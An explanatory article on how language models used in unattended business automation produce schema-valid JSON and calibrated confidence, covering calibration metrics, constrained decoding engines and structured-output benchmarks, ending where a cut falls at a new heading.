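# Structured output and calibrated confidence in AI systems used for business automation

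## What automated software needs from a model's answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Some businesses connect such models directly to other software, so that the reply triggers an action, such as a payment, a refund or an entry in a customer's file, before any person has seen it. The software needs two things from the reply that an ordinary conversation does not require. The first is structured output, an answer in a fixed form that a program can read without interpretation. The second is calibrated confidence, a probability attached to the answer that matches how often such answers are right. Engineers build and test the two in different ways, and a system can have either one without the other.

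### An invoice that nobody reads

A company that pays its suppliers automatically might receive an invoice as a PDF. Its software sends the PDF to an online chat model and asks for the supplier, the amount and the due date. A payment program then uses the model's reply to schedule the transfer, without anyone reading the reply first.

Along with the invoice goes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that an answer must have. Here the schema requires a supplier as text, an amount as a number and a due date as a date. The reply comes back in JSON, a plain-text notation for labeled values that nearly every programming language can read:

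```json
{"supplier": "Norden Paper", "amount": 1480.00, "due_date": "2027-01-15"}
```

The model writes its reply one at a time in tokens (words or fragments of words or numbers), choosing each according to probabilities it computes. A request for JSON makes valid JSON more likely but does not guarantee it. Pawar (2026), in *How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM*, describes the resulting errors in a tool that reads résumés. Some replies came wrapped in formatting marks that the instructions had forbidden, and some broke off halfway because they hit a length limit. One put "2019 - Present" into a single field where the schema had separate start and end dates. Another gave an end date of December 31, 2024 for a job that the résumé clearly marked as current.

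The invented date differs from the other failures because the software cannot detect it. If the model writes "1,480 plus tax" in the invoice's amount field, the payment program cannot convert the text to a number, so it stops and logs an error. The payment may go out late, but an employee can investigate and no money has moved. If the model instead writes 14800.00, every field is present and has the right type, so the program pays ten times what the company owes. The company won't find out until somebody reconciles the accounts, and may not even then.

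In the résumé tool, a person sees the extracted fields, and Pawar reports that users spot a wrong date in about two seconds. The payment program has no such user. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should be more reliable the more autonomy they have, because a person who approves each output catches failures, whereas in an unattended workflow the output is already the final action. An agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps with software tools) that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. They also tested 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk, where the models could issue refunds and change bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models broke the rules much less often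 overall.

### Errors along a chain of steps

Extraction is rarely the only step. The software may also have to recognize the email as an invoice, match the supplier to a vendor list, find the purchase order, rule out a duplicate and choose a ledger account. If there are $N$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = p^{N}.$$

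If each of the ten steps in processing an invoice succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so roughly one invoice in ten goes wrong somewhere. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) sets out the same formula, which gives a 100-step chain a success rate of 36.6%. Each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time to raise that rate to about 90%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from an early mistake and errors that depend on one another can push the real success rate well above or below $p^N$. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) measured how far off the formula can be by giving 19 models jobs made up of requests to simulated web services, either singly or in chains of up to 20 jobs. Models completed 92.9% of the single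 jobs and 74.4% of the 20-job chains, excluding chains that no model could finish. Multiplying the single-job success rates predicts only 41.4% for those chains.

Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depends on, so errors in other steps don't lower the score. The rest is plausibly due to errors clustering, since a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too. Errors probably cluster in invoice processing as well, because a clean PDF makes every step easy, while a smudged scan causes errors in several. The 90% figure for ten steps is then somewhat pessimistic, but longer chains are still less reliable.

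For a payment program, how those long chains failed is more worrying than how often they failed. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the model did the work correctly and went wrong only in the final answer, such as by giving a wrong value or omitting a field. Nearly all of the 169 came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may not carry over to other jobs. The model asked for clarification or reported that it could not continue in just seven of the 219 runs, and submitted an answer in the rest.

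Even on easy work, a model may not reach 99% accuracy per step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of the same question.

### Valid format, correct content, trustworthy confidence

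An answer is valid if it fits its schema. A program can check this from the answer and the schema alone, and constrained decoding can ensure it in advance by blocking every token that would break the schema. Whether the content is correct depends on the invoice. Software can catch some errors by checking that the supplier is on the vendor list or that the line items add up to the total, but these checks miss a plausible due date copied from the wrong line.

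Trustworthy confidence differs from both because it is a property of many answers taken together, not of any single answer. If the model gives an amount a confidence of 0.95 and the amount is wrong, the confidence may still have been right, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong. To find out whether 0.95 means 95%, somebody has to check many of these answers against their invoices and count how many are correct.

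A model can meet any of these three requirements while failing another. "Fourteen hundred and eighty dollars, due mid-January" may be correct, but it is not valid. The reply with 14800.00 is valid but wrong. A model might read 97 invoices in 100 correctly and attach a confidence of 0.60 to each, in which case a cautious company would send them all to a clerk even though nearly all were right. Or it might read only 55 in 100 correctly, on bad scans, and attach 0.55 to each. Its extraction would be poor but its confidence figure accurate, so the company would at least learn that it should not automate the job.

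Software can get a confidence figure from a chat model by asking it to write one in its answer (stated confidence) or by reading the probability the model gave to the text it wrote (token probability). Decision models instead return probabilities over a fixed set of options and write no text. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, caution against taking chat models' figures at face value. A stated confidence is generated text, and the token probability of "yes" is not the probability that yes is the right answer. Constrained decoding can ensure that a confidence field holds a number between 0 and 1, but not that the number is calibrated.

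### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Written out, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

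$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" drew attention to calibration by showing that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. An old, simple image classifier had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was far too confident.

Nobody can test that condition at every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the answers into $M$ groups, called bins, by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all $n$ answers:

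$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose the invoice model has processed 100 invoices and a clerk has checked them all. It gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those were right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 0.70, and 22 were right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 54/60 = 0.90, a gap of 0.05. In the lower bin it is 22/40 = 0.55, a gap of 0.15. So

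$$\text{ECE} = 0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09.$$

The model is overconfident in both bins. A company that took the 0.95 literally would expect three wrong payments among the 60 but would make six.

Sixty answers is a small bin. Even if the true accuracy there were 95%, six or more errors would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. The clerk's mistakes can also make the model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer might be marked wrong. Published benchmarks contain such errors too. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, and when they dropped those tasks, the models' measured calibration improved markedly.

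The same 100 invoices show a deeper problem with ECE. The model got 54 + 22 = 76 of them right. Imagine another model that gives the same answers but attaches a confidence of 0.76 to every one. All its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.76, so its ECE is zero, better than the first model's. Yet the company can't use these confidence values to decide which invoices to check, because the 24 wrong amounts have the same value as the 76 right ones. Rafe and Das write that when nobody can trust the confidence values, the only choices are to check everything or check nothing. The same is true here, even though the confidence is accurate on average.

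The example does not depend on its round numbers. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each true probability exactly will almost never report the same figure twice. If every distinct figure forms its own group, each group holds a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and the gap between figure and outcome is always at least one third. A forecaster who reports 0.5 every time has an ECE near zero on a large sample. Wider bins do not solve the problem. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that the result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, and that uniformly high confidence looks good whenever accuracy is high. A model that reads 97 invoices in 100 correctly and assigns 0.99 confidence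 to all of them has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence figures do not help identify the three it misread.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does better on this point. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

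A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors dominate. The invoice model scores 0.164 and always reporting 0.76 scores 0.182, so the model ranks first, as the company would want. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds. However, it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration.

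### Choosing what to check

To pick out the invoices that a person should look at, the company needs confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever the scale. Researchers call this ranking ability, or discrimination. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 100 invoices yield 76 × 24 = 1,824 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 972 of them and 720 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.73. With a constant confidence of 0.76, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

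Ranking is useful only once the company sets a threshold and lets the software act on everything above it. Coverage is the share of cases whose confidence is high enough to be handled without a person. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it, for medical classification, as the proportion of cases for which the model makes a prediction. Coverage means little without the error rate among the cases handled automatically, which researchers call selective risk. With a threshold of 0.90, the invoice model has a coverage of 60%, and 6 of the 60 automatic payments are wrong. The clerk reads the other 40 invoices and finds 18 of the 24 total errors.

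The table compares the invoice model with the constant one. The middle column shows the results of the simplest form of recalibration, in which the company keeps the model but replaces its confidence figures of 0.95 and 0.70 with the accuracies the clerk found, 0.90 and 0.55.

| Measure, on the same 100 answers | 0.95 and 0.70 | Recalibrated to 0.90 and 0.55 | Always 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
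| Brier score | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.182 |
| Ranking ability (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.90 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Wrong answers handled without a person | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 | none handled |

Recalibration reduces the ECE to zero without changing the ranking. That zero is optimistic because the correction is tested on the same answers used to make it, and some error would return on new invoices. The company can now expect six wrong payments in 60 before they happen and decide whether that is tolerable, but it has no better way of finding the six. For that, the model would need a more informative score, with more than two values. With only two, a threshold can let through none of the invoices, 60 of them or all 100.

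In real models, calibration and ranking ability don't always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Ranking ability had also generally improved in the customer-service test, but not on a set of general research and reasoning tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked cases better than chance but had worse Brier scores than a constant answer of 0.5. Their probabilities were systematically too low and took only a handful of distinct values. Telling the models to start from 0.5, the true base rate in that test, modestly improved calibration but made the ranking worse.

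## How chat-model services guarantee the format of an answer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let a customer attach a schema to a request, and their software prevents nearly all replies that don't match the schema. The guarantee covers only the format, and it has exceptions that a payment program needs to handle.

### From asking for JSON to enforcing a schema

Until mid-2023, developers who wanted JSON from a chat model could only ask for it in the prompt. In notes from a 2024 OpenAI developer event, the programmer Simon Willison describes them as "begging" for it. OpenAI added function calling in June 2023, which helped a little. With function calling, developers describe a function in their own software, and the model writes the function's inputs as JSON.

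Prompting alone still failed with much newer models. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, used Google's Gemini to divide coverage into separate stories. Its *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that with some prompts up to half of the JSON objects were invalid, and that a growing library of cleanup routines did not solve the problem. The output became nearly flawless once the team enforced a schema.

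In November 2023 OpenAI introduced JSON mode, which constrained the model to write syntactically correct JSON but didn't make it follow the customer's schema. For the invoice, the model could reply `{"vendor": "Norden Paper", "total": "1,480 plus tax"}`, which is valid JSON but has the wrong field names and text in place of a number. If nothing in the conversation asks for JSON, the model may also write blank space until it hits the length limit, because JSON's syntax allows blank space. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide still warns about this problem.

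OpenAI began enforcing customers' own schemas on August 6, 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024), the launch post, gives scores on the company's own test of complex schemas. GPT-4 from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Those models are long out of date, but the results still show why training was not enough. At 93%, a company that processed 1,000 documents a day with schemas that difficult would have had about 70 failures daily.

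On November 5, 2025, Google added support for standard JSON Schema to Gemini, which already accepted schemas in a narrower notation. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) lists the additions, including alternative structures, recursive schemas and numeric limits. Anthropic's version appears to have launched the same month, since the label that developers had to add to their requests was dated November 13, 2025. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced it as a public beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and it has since become generally available. The launch-time edition of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Enforcement ensures that the program receives the number 2 instead of the word "two" or the text "2", which the model might otherwise send.

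### Constrained decoding step by step

To generate each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3.1. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the sampler can pick, without changing the model.

Before the model writes anything, the engine (the software that enforces the schema) compiles the schema into rules for which characters may follow which. During generation, it tracks the answer's current position in those rules. Suppose the model has written `{"supplier": "Norden Paper", "amount": `. The schema requires a number here, so the next token may begin with a digit or a minus sign but not with a quotation mark or a letter. The engine marks every other token as invalid in a list of permitted and forbidden tokens called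 the mask. It has to compute a new mask after each token because an opening brace, for example, is valid at the start of the answer but not in the middle of a field name. The engine blocks the token that ends the answer until the object is complete.

To apply the mask, the engine sets the scores of invalid tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out that this preserves the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. If $V$ is the set of valid tokens and $p(t)$ the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability is

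$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{v \in V} p(v)} \quad \text{for } t \in V, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The sampler picks a token from these rescaled probabilities, the engine advances by that token, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic applies the rules only to the final answer, so any reasoning the model writes first is generated without a mask.

### What rescaling removes

Suppose the company also asks the model whether to approve each invoice. For one of them the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "unclear", 0.3 to "approved" and 0.2 to "rejected", and for simplicity each word is a single token. The schema allows only "approved" and "rejected". The mask removes "unclear", and the two remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so

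$$p'(\text{approved}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.6, \qquad p'(\text{rejected}) = \frac{0.2}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.4.$$

The software receives "approved" with a token probability of 0.6, and nothing in the answer shows that the model's most probable reply was that neither option fitted. Another invoice might have had 0.97 on "unclear", 0.018 on "approved" and 0.012 on "rejected", and it would also come out as "approved" at 0.6. So would an invoice for which the model gave "unclear" no probability at all. A company that uses the token probability to decide which doubtful cases to send to a clerk would treat all three alike.

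Rescaling discards the original total probability of the valid tokens, which was 0.5 for one invoice and 0.03 for the other. An engine could record that total, but adding "unclear" to the schema as a third option is simpler. Similarly, if the schema requires a due date and the invoice has none, the model has to write some date. One of OpenAI's launch examples avoids this by allowing a due-date field to contain either text or `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value.

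Some of the loss probably happens before the mask is applied. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds instructions that describe the expected format, and a model instructed to choose between two words will tend to put little probability on a third. The doubt then does not appear in the token probabilities, so recording the total would not recover it.

Rescaling also works one token at a time, without looking ahead to the rest of the answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format permits only plain digits. The mask blocks the comma, so the model has to continue in a way it usually wouldn't, and it might add an extra zero and finish with 890000. This would be the same kind of error as the invoice amount of 14800.00, but caused by the enforcement itself.

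### Tokens that cross boundaries

The rules describe characters, but the model writes tokens, which may contain several characters. The model might follow `"Norden Paper` with a token that is only a closing quotation mark, with `",`, which also moves on to the next field, or with `"}`, which also closes the whole object. In the supplier field, `"}` is invalid because the amount and the due date are still missing, but it is valid in the due-date field, which comes last. The engine therefore has to take into account what surrounds a piece of text to determine which tokens are valid inside it, and it may have to apply several rules in sequence to a single token.

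A finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, can do this for the invoice schema. Its only memory is its current state, which is enough because the invoice has three fields in a fixed order and so a limited number of possible positions. The engine can compute the valid tokens for every state in advance and look them up while the model generates the answer.

A finite automaton cannot enforce the format of data that can nest to any depth, such as a manufacturer's parts list in which assemblies contain smaller assemblies. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, and an automaton with a fixed number of states can match them only up to a fixed depth. A context-free grammar has no such limit because its rules can refer to one another and to themselves, so a "part" may contain a list of "parts". To follow such a grammar, an engine uses a pushdown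 automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack when a structure opens and removes the entry when the structure closes. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason, and gives the example of a web page whose elements can contain elements of the same kind.

But the stack can grow without limit, so the engine can no longer compute the valid tokens for every possible stack in advance. Checking all 128,000 tokens against the stack at each step would be slow. When Dong and colleagues ran a pushdown automaton without most of their optimizations, each mask took about 66 milliseconds. In their tests of the full system, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 6 milliseconds to produce a token.

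### How the engines keep the cost down

Outlines, an open-source library that OpenAI credits as one of its inspirations, converts the schema into a regular expression (a pattern that a finite automaton can match) and does most of the computation before generation starts. This causes a long wait for the first token. In the versions that Geng and colleagues tested, compiling took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds, depending on the collection of schemas.

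XGrammar, the engine that Dong and colleagues built, uses a pushdown automaton but does most of the checking in advance. Many tokens stay inside the current rule or open a new structure within it. Their validity depends only on the top of the stack, so XGrammar can compute it ahead of time and store the results. Only a token that finishes the current rule and continues into the surrounding one, such as `"}`, requires checking the whole stack. For Llama 3.1 and ordinary JSON, that applies to 1,134 tokens, less than 1% of the vocabulary. XGrammar cuts these to 120 by working out which characters can follow each rule and ruling out tokens that don't fit. With all the optimizations, computing a mask took 0.018 milliseconds. The CPU does this while the GPU runs the model, so the total time per token rose only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

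The Guidance library runs on an engine called llguidance, which does almost no compiling. The engine computes each mask during generation with an Earley parser, an algorithm that keeps a list of the partly matched rules that could still apply. Guidance also saves time by fast-forwarding. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, the library inserts the text without running the model.

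Agents create a further difficulty because each request may offer the model a different set of software tools, each with its own schema. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar appeared twice, but 95.6% of the smaller structures within the grammars did. XGrammar-2 therefore stores and reuses these structures, and it computes most masks only when they are needed during generation. In a test with realistic tool calls, compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

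Customers of the commercial services notice the delay from compiling a schema mainly the first time they use it. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2024, it said the delay would be under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use, so a company that processes invoices every day would rarely wait.

### JSONSchemaBench

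Geng and colleagues studied how these tools handle schemas that people actually use. They collected 9,558 schemas in ten groups. About 5,800 came from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the team sorted by size. Others came from function descriptions for chat models, Kubernetes (a system for running software on many servers), the analytics company Snowplow, *The Washington Post* and a public catalog of schemas. The team tested six frameworks: Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar, the grammar engine in the llama.cpp software, and the services of OpenAI and Google.

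Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a framework accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model's answer then passes an independent check. True coverage is the share for which the framework permits every valid answer and blocks every invalid one, which nobody can test exhaustively because a schema can have infinitely many answers. Dividing empirical by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which estimates how reliable a framework is once it has accepted a schema.

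The table gives declared coverage, then empirical coverage, for three of the groups. The open-source frameworks all ran on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the frameworks.

| Framework | Function descriptions | GitHub, medium size | GitHub, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no enforcement | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
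| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |
| Google | 86% / 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

OpenAI rejected most of the GitHub schemas but produced valid answers for nearly all those it accepted. The open-source frameworks accepted far more but often failed to produce a valid answer. Outlines mostly exceeded the time limits set by Geng and colleagues, which were 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for writing the answer. OpenAI's approach is safer for a payment program because a developer sees a rejected schema while building the system, whereas a rule that the engine accepts but ignores may cause trouble only months later, with a real invoice.

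In a second test, Geng and colleagues measured that danger more directly, using the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples. They checked which examples each open-source engine would allow. XGrammar wrongly permitted invalid answers in 38 of the 43 categories they used, and Guidance in only one. But Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. XGrammar's developers had evidently preferred to accept a schema and rely on the model to follow some of its rules.

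Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without enforcement, largely because of fast-forwarding. Outlines and llama.cpp took 27 to 47 milliseconds. Guidance also beat XGrammar in a separate comparison. These results call for some caution because Guidance's own developers released the benchmark. A year later, Li and colleagues, who build XGrammar, reported the opposite ranking on tool calls, where llguidance added between 0.25 and more than 1 millisecond per token and XGrammar-2 added less. Each team found its own engine fastest on the kind of work that engine was designed for.

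Geng and colleagues tested answer quality by giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model three sets of reasoning problems. With every framework, the model did as well as it did without constraints, or up to 4 percentage points better. Other researchers, however, have found that forcing a format lowers accuracy.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The coverage figures describe software from late 2024, and the services now support more features. OpenAI accepted no text patterns or numeric ranges then, but now accepts both. According to a post on its developer forum, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, an early limit was 100 fields and 5 levels of nesting. OpenAI now allows 5,000 fields and 10 levels. The next table compares the current rules in OpenAI's guide, the current edition of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs*.

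| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | yes | no | yes, since 2025 |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Text patterns | yes | simple ones | not listed |
| Published size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types, 20 enforced tools per request | no figures, but the service may reject very large or deep schemas |

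The entry on recursion in Gemini is in dispute because dottxt, a company with a competing service, lists the feature as missing. Anthropic limits optional fields and alternative types because they add to the work of compiling a schema. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and the service stops compiling any schema that takes longer than 180 seconds.

Enforcing a rule through the schema can produce a wrong answer, even when the service supports the rule. Suppose the schema caps the amount at 10,000 and a genuine invoice is for 14,800. Once the model has written 1480, the mask blocks another zero, and the answer could come out as 1480, which fits the schema but is incorrect. If the company instead leaves the cap out of the schema and compares the amount with 10,000 afterwards, the model can write the full amount and the company can send it to a clerk.

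Chat-model services mostly cannot guarantee that an answer follows rules connecting several fields. For example, a company might want to require a bank account number only if the payment method is a transfer. JSON Schema can express that condition, but none of the six frameworks that Geng and colleagues examined supported the keywords for it, `if` and `dependencies`. According to dottxt, neither its own service nor those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support a newer equivalent, `dependentSchemas`. Developers can sometimes get around this by defining two alternative structures, one for transfers with an account number and one for other payments without it. Standard JSON Schema cannot express the rules that the line items must add up to the total or that the due date must follow the invoice date, so the company has to check those with ordinary code.

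A reply can be invalid even when the service fully supports the schema. An answer that reaches the length limit stops there, perhaps halfway through a field. A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds and return a refusal instead of the JSON. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the reason for stopping as a refusal, but the web request still returns a success code, and the customer pays for the tokens. A program that checks only the success code would try to read the refusal as the requested data. Both companies report why the model stopped, so the software can check that first.

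One exception in Anthropic's service is that the model may change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list, typically in a word that follows a space. For example, a schema might allow "Bank transfer" and the answer might contain "Bank Transfer". The service returns no error and reports a normal reason for stopping. A payment program that compares the two exactly will find no match, so Anthropic advises customers to ignore capitalization when they compare such values.

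None of the three companies guarantees that the values are correct. OpenAI warned at launch that a model could still make mistakes inside a valid object, and Google tells developers to always validate the values in their own software.

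## How often correctly formatted answers hold wrong values: the Structured Output Benchmark

JSONSchemaBench mostly measured whether answers fit their schemas, not how often their values were wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) scored the values as well. All 21 models tested returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, yet none got more than 80.4% of the values right. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, also makes Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall among the 21 models.

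### The records and their correct answers

Each test item, or record, has a source text, a question, a schema and a correct answer. The 5,000 text records come from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The 209 image records come from PDFs with tables, multiple columns, small print or old scans. The 115 audio records come from recordings of meetings with three to five speakers.

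The team gave every model the same checked transcript of each PDF and the same human transcript of each meeting, rather than page images or audio. The scores therefore leave out mistakes in reading scans or recognizing speech, so a company that starts from scanned invoices should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

A person wrote the schema and the correct answer for each record, working from first drafts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that they could accept or edit. The same model later flagged missing fields and values that the source did not support. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated each record from 0 to 100 for accuracy, grounding and schema quality, and the team discarded any record that scored below 60 on any of the three. People reviewed every image and audio record. For text, five samples of 100 records suggested that about 3% still contained errors, and the team corrected the ones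 it found.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the 21 tested models. Since the scoring requires exact wording, the model may benefit wherever a reviewer kept its phrasing. It came fourth on text and first on audio.

### Scoring a nested answer

One text record asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. Leaving aside a free-text explanation that the schema also requires, the correct answer is:

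```json
{"directors": [
    {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
    {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}],
 "are_same_nationality": false}
```

The scoring program flattens this into one path per value, numbering list entries from zero. Suppose a model gets everything right except that it writes "United States" for Ashby's nationality.

| Path | Correct value | Model's value | Match |
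|---|---|---|---|
| directors.0.name | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | yes |
| directors.0.nationality | American | United States | no |
| directors.1.name | Ciro Ippolito | Ciro Ippolito | yes |
| directors.1.nationality | Italian | Italian | yes |
| are_same_nationality | false | false | yes |

Value accuracy, the benchmark's main measure, is the share of paths in the correct answer where the model's value matches exactly. If $G$ is the set of those paths, $g(p)$ the correct value at path $p$ and $m(p)$ the model's value, then

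$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : m(p) = g(p)\}|}{|G|} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

This reply would pass a plain schema check and three of the benchmark's other measures, which look for missing fields, extra fields and wrong types. A softer measure called faithfulness gives partial credit for shared words. "American film director" would score 0.5 on the nationality field, but "United States" scores zero because it shares no word with "American". The strictest measure, the perfect response rate, counts only replies in which everything matches, so this reply scores zero.

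Value accuracy can be well below the share of values that a person would call right. If the model had listed Ippolito first, all four director values would have counted as wrong and the score would have been 0.2. If it had added a third director, the score would have been zero, because a text record scores zero when its set of paths differs too much from the correct one. Every value in an invalid reply also counts as wrong. A model could hardly give a perfect response on this record, because its explanation would have to match the reviewer's word for word.

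### Results by source

In the main test, the prompt included the schema, but no service enforced it. The team also turned off reasoning (the text a model writes to itself before answering) wherever the provider allowed it. The rate of valid JSON ranged from 84.5% for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B to 99.3% for GPT-5.4. GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, had the highest value accuracy, at 80.4%. These combined figures give harder schemas more weight, and text accounts for about 93% of the total, so the separate results are more informative.

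| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average source length, in tokens | 919 | 527 | 7,373 |
| Schemas rated hard | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| Valid JSON, worst to best model | 86% to 99.9% | 75% to 99.5% | 54% to 99% |
| Value accuracy, worst to best model | 69% to 83% | 43% to 67% | 9% to 24% |
| Best perfect response rate | 53% | 13% | under 1% |

Because invalid replies score zero, dividing a model's value accuracy by its rate of valid JSON gives the accuracy within its valid replies. On text, this accuracy ranges from 76% for Schematron-8B to 85% for GLM-4.7, so 15% to 24% of the values in valid replies failed to match. GPT-OSS-20B ranks last with an overall value accuracy of 69%, mainly because of invalid replies, but its accuracy within valid replies is 81%.

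Singh and colleagues conclude that format is not the bottleneck on any of the three sources. That conclusion is fair for most models on text but less so for images, where Google's Gemma 4 31B leads with 67.2% and GLM-4.7 scores 57.5%. Among valid replies, both score about 68%, so Gemma's entire lead over GLM comes from returning valid JSON more often (99.5% of the time, compared with 84.9%).

The low audio scores are probably due in part to the length of the transcripts. Many correct answers for the meetings are also short summaries, such as "Write baseline for prototype", which a model can word differently even when it understands the discussion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.237 on exact matches in audio and 0.464 when it got credit for shared words. Length cannot explain the image results, because the image sources are shorter than the Wikipedia ones. Harder schemas and noisy transcripts of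 old scans are more likely causes.

### Kinds of error

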